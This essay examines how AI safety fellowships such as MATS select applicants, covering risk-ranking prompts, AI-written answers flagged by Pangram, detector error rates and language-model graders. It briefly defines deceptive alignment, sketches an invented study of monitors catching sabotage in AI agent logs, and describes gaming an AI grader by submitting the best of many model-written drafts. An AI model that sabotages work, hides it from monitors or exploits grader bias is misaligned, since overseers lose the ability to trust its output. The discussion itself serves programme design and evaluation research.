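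Shared terms also save mentors time, because a mentor with only a few minutes for each answer can judge an idea much faster if the applicant doesn't have to explain the problem from the beginning. For example, in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-lead Ryan Kidd said that applicants who don't understand deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to hide other goals, could be at a serious disadvantage with mentors who study how to control such models. He thought this knowledge probably mattered less for most interpretability streams.

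The drawbacks are harder to see because they involve people who never get in. A programme may turn away a good researcher who would have learned the terms in a week. Applicants who learn that certain risks score well will write about those risks, and mentors will see the same ideas repeatedly. Applicants can also easily pretend to share the field's priorities to win a place.

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion (*Simon Lermen's Shortform*), Lermen, who had attended MATS twice, thought that most fellows in the later cohort were very concerned about human extinction from AI, but that some had hardly considered it. Lermen proposed a test in which candidates, without internet access or AI tools, would explain, for example, why training an AI with rewards could lead it to seek power, and why something smarter than people would or wouldn't be very dangerous.

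One commenter objected that people can do great work against a risk they don't believe in, such as building good software tools for safety researchers. The commenter thought the field was short of people who could carry out ideas, since senior researchers already had more good ideas than they could use. Another replied that people who don't care about the risk will take the highest-paying job, which won't be building tools for safety research. The first commenter said that curiosity and pride in one's work also motivate people. The second answered that people with those motives could satisfy them more easily by helping to build more powerful AI.

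The reply about motives is the stronger one for a fellowship, because a fellowship has almost no control over what people do after it ends, whereas an employer who needs a software tool can pay for it and check that it works. The sceptical commenter was partly persuaded, writing that mentors might think only about finishing the current project, so MATS could reasonably look for people who would still be reducing the risk years later. The commenter thought MATS could do this without giving up much technical skill, because it had about 100 applications for every place. The real figure for summer 2025 was closer to 23, so MATS could still be somewhat selective but would have to give up more skill. The commenter still thought that Lermen's questions would be easy to game.

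The participants also disagreed about whether the field has enough good ideas. If it does, a programme should mostly look for people who can run experiments, and their views on risk matter less; otherwise, the programme needs people who can tell which research is worth doing. One participant recalled that between a third and a half of the projects in an earlier MATS cohort were about interpreting the inner workings of models, and worried that strong engineers were following a few senior researchers without being able to judge whether the work was useful. So a programme that ignores applicants' understanding of the field can also end up with conformists, because its fellows will accept whatever their mentors think is important.

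MATS had responded to a similar worry in 2023, after critics said that programmes like it were filling the field with people who deferred to others. It said it told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning to learn how their mentor sees the problem without simply accepting that view. The research plans were meant to help with this by making fellows argue for their own projects. MATS also took mentors with opposing views and mixed fellows from different streams in its housing and discussion groups. Several fellows switched mentors when their interests changed.

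These measures probably help, but they only affect people already admitted. In the same reply, MATS said that its fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities, and that its application was deliberately demanding and required serious engagement with AI safety questions. A reference order makes this tension worse, because applicants lose points for disagreeing with it, yet the programme tells those it admits to think for themselves.

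In its 2023 reply, MATS also estimated that one more typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten typical researchers who make AI more capable, since most of the latter work on things that hardly matter. If that's right, a strict rule does more harm than good when it keeps out one good safety researcher along with four people who would have gone on to build more capable AI. But places are limited, so each of those four would also have taken a place from somebody else. The case for a strict rule therefore depends mostly on how good the next person on the list is, and MATS had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026.

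Many mentors seem less interested in broad knowledge of the field than the programme is. In January 2026, Kidd said that selection didn't put much emphasis on it, mostly because mentors didn't necessarily want it. Good past research and a strong reference mattered more. Kidd thought this low emphasis might be a weakness, because fellows without that knowledge can find halfway through a project that they don't know how their work fits in or how to choose the next question.

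That seems at odds with the ranking score, which predicted the same mentors' choices fairly well. Some mentors may care more about priorities than Kidd suggests, or applicants who give conventional rankings may also tend to have better references and more relevant research. MATS could test this by comparing applicants with similar records but different ranking scores.

Lermen argued that understanding the problem matters more now that AI systems can do much of the implementation. Similarly, according to the programme notes for Kidd's interview, people who mainly run experiments have been in the highest demand, but coding agents are starting to change that.

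### Knowledge, agreement and judgement

An applicant who matches the reference order may know what people in the field think, agree with them, or have reached the same order independently. A programme should care which, because knowledge is quick to teach, agreement may predict what a fellow does after the programme, and independent reasoning shows the judgement that the other prompts in these applications are meant to test.

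In an invented example, three people apply. Ana has read the arguments for years, thinks the usual order of risks is wrong, and can explain why. Ben copied the order from a podcast. Chloe has never read anything on AI safety, but given the facts, she quickly sees which risk is most urgent. The ranking score would put Ben first, although most mentors would probably prefer Ana or Chloe.

Different prompts would separate them:

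| Prompt | What it mainly tests | Who does well |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the best case for working on a risk that you would not put first | Knowledge | Ana |
| Describe something you gave up or changed because of your concern about AI | Agreement | Whoever has acted on a concern |
| Here are the facts about two invented risks; decide where five new researchers should go | Judgement | Ana and Chloe |

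Another of Lermen's suggestions, similar to the prompt about knowledge, is to have candidates choose a prominent AI safety thinker and explain that person's basic views from memory. This is fairer to people who disagree, because they can get full marks for an accurate summary. Two of Lermen's test questions also ended with "or why not", which lets a sceptic explain their disagreement. But Lermen was pessimistic about anyone who had not yet concluded that AI is an existential danger, and a marker who shares that pessimism might find it hard to give a sceptic full marks.

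Agreement with the field's priorities is the hardest thing to test reliably. Asking applicants what they gave up is better than asking what they believe, since a referee can confirm that someone left a job. But people with savings can afford to give up more, and some applicants who want to do safety research have had no chance to prove it. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* included reviewers' ratings of applicants' motivation for two cohorts, and found that no measure was a consistently strong predictor of mentors' later ratings. The mentors' ratings include a mark for alignment with MATS's mission, which should have given a good test of motivation an advantage.

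For the prompt about judgement, suppose that 500 people already work on risk A, which has a 1% chance of killing 10 million people. Ten people work on risk B, which has a 0.1% chance of killing 50 million. The expected number of deaths is 100,000 for A and 50,000 for B, but the five researchers would increase the effort on A by 1% and the effort on B by 50%. If extra effort helps about equally in both cases, B is the much better choice, though a quick answer would pick A because its expected number of deaths is higher.

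The programme could then reveal that nobody can study B for another five years because the systems involved don't exist yet. A good candidate would change their answer or explain why preparing early is still worthwhile. Chloe can do this without having read anything, and Ben's podcast won't help him much. But the question isn't neutral, because comparing expected deaths and asking how many people already work on a problem are habits that AI safety partly took from effective altruism. A candidate who thinks preventing an injustice matters more than preventing the most deaths might reason just as well and still lose marks.

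A programme that wants to keep the ranking could hide the order from the marker and mark only the written reasons, which would give Ana a fair chance. The marker could still guess much of her order from her reasons, but would have to judge whether they made sense. MATS already has almost 2,000 of these explanations, so it could test whether marks given this way predict mentors' choices better than the ranking score does.

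### What rejected applicants find out

Applicants can learn the general standard before they apply. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) described its ideal applicant as strongly motivated to work in the field and about as familiar with it as someone who had finished a BlueDot course. SPAR tells applicants to name particular papers or topics, rather than say they follow discussions, so that mentors can see what they know. This advice is useful, but it rewards people who have already done the reading.

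Most rejected applicants learn very little about what was wrong. Nearly all rejection letters from AI safety programmes in 2026 encouraged people to apply again, and almost half recommended BlueDot. Some were just a few generic sentences. Applicants who get such a letter can't tell whether the problem was their view of AI risk, their coding or a shortage of places. Someone who has already taken BlueDot's courses may conclude that they need more of the same, when they needed to explain their reasoning better.

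MATS sent different letters at different stages, and at least one person who reached the last stage got long comments, largely generated by a language model, on their work test. Constellation described what its strongest applicants had done, and Lateral told people when they had only just missed out. ML4Good, which runs short training courses, had seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant, including people who were overqualified or better suited to another track.

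Jacob's public post on Lateral's applications probably helps more people than a private letter could, because future applicants can read it too. They can also use it to imitate what Lateral wants, but keeping the standard secret would only favour insiders, as would keeping Nanda's list of problems secret.

This is a particular problem for questions with a fixed answer. If MATS told applicants how their ranking differed from the reference order, the next round's applicants could all score 100. For the question about two invented risks, a programme could publish last year's version with several marked answers, including a good one that reached an unusual conclusion, and then write a new question. Applicants would learn how to reason about such a problem, which is what the programme wants them to be able to do.

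## Answers written with AI

When MATS asked applicants in summer 2026 to explain their top three AI risks, a language model probably wrote about a fifth of the answers. MATS ran applicants' text through Pangram, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written. Of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to analyse, 772 (37%) had at least one text that scored 0.9 or more on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI).

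| Text | Number analysed | Share scoring 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of top three risks | 1,977 | 22% |
| First writing sample | 378 | 7% |
| Second writing sample | 307 | 12% |
| Empirical track, option A | 516 | 38% |
| Empirical track, option B | 1,072 | 33% |
| Policy and strategy track, option A | 116 | 42% |
| Policy and strategy track, option B | 291 | 44% |
| Technical governance track, option A | 111 | 51% |
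| Technical governance track, option B | 236 | 51% |

MATS doesn't seem to have published the wording of options A and B. Their counts differ, so applicants on each track probably answered only one of the two. The writing samples have the lowest rates, perhaps because many applicants had written theirs earlier for other readers. It's unclear why technical governance has the highest, but some people may have added it as a second track and used a model to answer its question.

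Nearly every risk explanation scored either 0 or at least 0.9, so a different cut-off would have changed little. But a high score doesn't show how much the applicant contributed. Someone who worked out an argument and asked a model to write it up could score the same as someone who pasted in the question.

### Why a lower success rate doesn't prove a penalty

Streams ranked 5.1% of the 430 applicants whose risk explanation Pangram flagged as AI-written, compared with 9.7% of the 1,546 whose explanation it classified as human-written. About 22 flagged applicants were ranked, and about 42 would have been at the other group's rate. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance.

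MATS's commentary says the data can't show whether reviewers penalised AI text or the answers were weaker. It then says that "the current implicit penalty seems to work", which assumes that reviewers did penalise AI text.

The gap could arise without any penalty for using AI. Suppose 1,000 applicants have strong records and 1,000 have weak ones, and streams rank 15% of the strong group and 3% of the weak group without considering who wrote the answers. If 10% of the strong applicants and 40% of the weak ones use AI, streams will rank 5.4% of the AI users and 10.2% of the others, which is close to what MATS found.

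In the real data, records probably differed less than this. The flagged group averaged a composite score of 1.47, compared with 1.69 for the human group, and the correlation between applicants' highest Pangram scores and their composites was only −0.09. So weaker records probably explain part of the gap, but not all.

Among the 765 people with analysed text in the last stage of the empirical track, a low Pangram score predicted getting ranked with an AUC of 0.552 (95% interval 0.510 to 0.591), compared with 0.574 among all applicants. This could be because mentors disliked AI text, or because people who let a model write for them put less effort into the rest of the application. MATS could find out more by having reviewers mark a sample of answers without seeing the Pangram scores or the CVs. If the flagged answers got lower marks, they were probably worse to read, which could explain the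 result without a deliberate penalty.

### How far to trust the detector

Pangram rarely flags human writing in other researchers' tests. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram's fourth version on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when AI text should have been very rare, and it flagged two. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both had low false positive rates for the label "AI", but Pangram's was much higher when the researchers also counted the label "mixed". MATS's cut-off of 0.9 is probably closer to counting only "AI".

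AI detectors still disagree about many texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 news articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and only ten of the second AI. The comparison can't show which detector was right about any of the 108.

People writing in a second language have more reason to worry about being wrongly flagged. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an earlier test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Using ChatGPT to improve the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays made the detectors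 flag far fewer of them.

Those detectors are old, and newer ones may be fairer. Turnitin reported that its own detector made significantly more mistakes with non-native writers only on texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The long answers on MATS's winter 2027 form are about 200 to 600 words, so some fall in the range where Turnitin found more mistakes. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 public detectors, but not Pangram, on academic writing by non-native speakers.

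Pangram's low overall error rate doesn't rule out a higher rate for second-language writers. If they wrote 5% of the essays and Pangram wrongly flagged 2% of theirs, that would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

These limits matter much more for decisions about individuals than for the 37% figure. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, it would have made at most 50 mistakes in the 5,004 texts MATS analysed, and more than 700 of the 772 flagged applicants would still have used AI. But someone who wrote four texts unaided would have nearly a 4% chance of at least one flag, assuming the mistakes are independent. A programme that automatically rejected flagged applicants would turn away some who had followed the rules, and they would have no good way to prove they had.

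### What programmes allow

In its analysis of the summer 2026 round, MATS recommended making its policy on AI use more explicit, so the policy at the time was probably vague. It did set some limits, since MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI on its research taste test.

For winter 2027, MATS doesn't let applicants use language models to write any part of the application unless a form or test explicitly permits it. But for its Residency, a longer programme for people with their own research or project plans, MATS welcomes AI tools as long as applicants disclose them.

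Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction from the MATS fellowship. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had dropped its ban on using AI in job applications. According to Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), candidates should write the first draft themselves and can then refine it with AI. Anthropic links to this guidance at the bottom of its advertisement for 2026 fellows, but under a heading about full-time jobs, so it's unclear whether the guidance applies to fellowship applications.

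| Programme | Rule on AI | What happens to people who use it |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral Workshop | Discouraged but not banned | Reviewers read the answer like any other |
| Nanda's research task, August 2025 | Recommended for both code and writing | Nanda rejects write-ups that read like careless AI output |
| MATS fellowship, winter 2027 | No AI writing without explicit permission | MATS monitors for it and may disqualify them |
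| MATS Residency | Allowed if disclosed | Reviewers consider it as one factor, but it isn't grounds for rejection |
| Anthropic jobs | Allowed for refining a draft, but not in take-home tests or live interviews unless Anthropic permits it | The guidance gives no penalty |

At the Lateral Workshop, AI-written applications consistently did worse. Jacob explains that they sounded and reasoned like everyone else's. AI improved weak applications slightly, but they were still far below the standard. It made strong ones more average, and reviewers were more likely to miss what was good about them. *Crafting an Authentic Application*, a guide from Oregon Health & Science University, also describes many applicants submitting the same AI-generated ideas.

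Reviewers only notice AI text that sounds like AI, though. If an applicant used a model well and edited the result carefully, Lateral's reviewers probably thought a person had written it. Their experience is good evidence that obvious AI writing does badly, but little evidence about the effect of AI help in general.

Nanda allows AI because he wants to know how well applicants will do as researchers with whatever tools they would really use. This reasoning makes sense for a 12-hour project, where the applicant still has to decide what to try and whether to believe the results. It is less convincing for a 300-word answer, because a model can do the whole task.

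A ban protects short answers only if most applicants obey it. Those who obey it compete with those who don't, and the high scores of the people MATS flagged on its taste test suggest that people who break the ban can do very well. A ban also hurts second-language writers more than native speakers, who need less help with their prose. The Residency explicitly lets second-language writers use AI to make their writing clearer. It can probably be less strict because it asks for a sample of past work and references who know that work, and then interviews or tests everyone on the shortlist.

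### What changes when a model can supply the idea

Current models can write a fluent proposal that cites relevant papers and includes a sensible experiment in a few minutes. They can also find most of the errors planted in a paper, write the code for a first experiment and often predict the direction of its result. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' first study rated ideas from a much weaker model as more novel than human researchers' ideas. So a clear, well-informed and reasonably original written answer no longer shows that the applicant has any of those qualities.

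A mentor may also be slow to notice how common an idea is. Suppose 200 people apply to a stream, 70 of them get their idea from a model, and most of those ideas are among the same five. The mentor will then see each of the five about 14 times. The first copy may look original and the tenth lazy, even though both applicants did the same thing. An applicant who thought of one of those ideas independently will look lazy too.

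As with prediction questions, the mentor can give the question to several models first, then credit each applicant for what their answer adds to the models'. This also works for programmes that let applicants use AI.

Choosing among ideas may separate candidates better than producing them. A stream could send everyone the same five model-written proposals and ask which to run first, which to drop and why. One proposal might depend on a dataset that lacks what the experiment needs, which would give the marker something definite to check. Models seem weaker at choosing, judging by Claude Fable 5's 60% agreement with researchers on Baig and colleagues' benchmark. But newer models may already do better, and a candidate at home can still ask one for help.

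Candidates have to do more of the thinking themselves in a live conversation. For example, in the invented proposal about monitoring AI agents, the applicant expected summaries to hide evidence of sabotage. An interviewer could ask what the applicant would do next if the experiment showed the opposite, with the monitor catching 85 of the 100 sabotaged logs from the summaries but only 60 from the full text.

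A good candidate might suggest that the monitor handles very long logs poorly. Or the model writing the summaries might have detected the sabotage and described it in alarming words, which would make the monitor's job easy. Reading ten of the summaries would help tell these explanations apart. A candidate who had merely submitted a model's proposal would have to work this out on the spot. If the candidate succeeded, it would hardly matter who wrote the form, because the mentor would have learned what they wanted to know.

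A 15-minute interview with each of the 804 people who reached the last stage in summer 2026 would have taken 201 hours, or only about two hours for each of 100 mentors. Mentors would also need time to prepare, and interviews favour people who speak quickly and confidently in English. A candidate on a video call could also use a model to suggest answers on the same screen. Even so, a mentor would probably learn more from two hours of asking questions than from two hours of reading polished answers.

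### When a model also does the marking

In MATS's summer 2026 round, a language model often graded answers that another language model had written. The rubrics for the policy and technical governance tracks included a score for analytical communication, and Pangram flagged 42% to 51% of the answers to those tracks' questions as AI-written. Anthropic, by contrast, says it doesn't let Claude make hiring decisions.

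A model that grades applications could easily favour text like its own. Its developers trained it to write in a way that their raters or grading models preferred, so it may give higher marks to applications written the same way. Applicants can exploit this without knowing the rubric. They can have a model write 20 answers, ask it to grade them and submit the best. If the programme uses a similar model, the mark will partly depend on how many drafts the applicant generated.

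MATS hasn't published a test of whether its grader did this. People with flagged explanations had lower composite scores, so any favouritism wasn't strong enough to put them ahead. But the composite mostly measures research and engineering skills, which a model can judge from a CV, so the marks for analytical communication would be a much better place to look for bias towards a writing style.

The accuracy of MATS's first-stage model isn't enough to answer the question either. MATS reports that the model had recommended advancing 97.7% of the applicant–stream pairs in which the stream later ranked the applicant. But it recommended advancing 91% of all pairs, so random recommendations at that rate would have included about 91% of the ranked pairs. The model did show some skill, as streams ranked the applicant in 5.9% of the pairs it rated "strong advance", 2.1% of those it rated "lean advance"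 and 0.7% of those it rated "lean reject". However, streams could see the recommendations when they chose, which may have increased the agreement.

A small human check would show whether the grader prefers AI text. Suppose people and the model both mark 50 flagged answers and 50 unflagged ones from 0 to 4, with these invented results:

| Answers | Average human mark | Average model mark | Difference |
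|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as AI | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Judged human | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.1 |

The model scores both groups higher, but it raises flagged answers by 0.6 more than the others, which is a problem because it reverses the order of the two groups. An equal increase wouldn't be a problem because everyone would benefit. Comparing 50 answers of each kind would usually reveal a gap that size.

The human markers might be the biased ones, since people who read hundreds of applications can come to dislike anything that sounds like AI. To check, MATS could have a model rewrite every answer in one style, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas, and then have both the human and AI markers mark the rewritten answers. If the gap between their marks disappeared, it was mostly about style; otherwise, they disagreed about the ideas themselves.

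People could also look for good applicants whom the model rejected. Stage 2 removed 1,187 people in summer 2026. Reading a random 100 of their applications for ten minutes each would take about 17 hours. The readers shouldn't see the model's scores first, because the scores would probably sway their judgment. If they found five people whom a mentor would have wanted, the best estimate for the whole group would be about 60, though the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 130. Streams ranked only 189 people in that round, so missing even 20 would be a serious loss.
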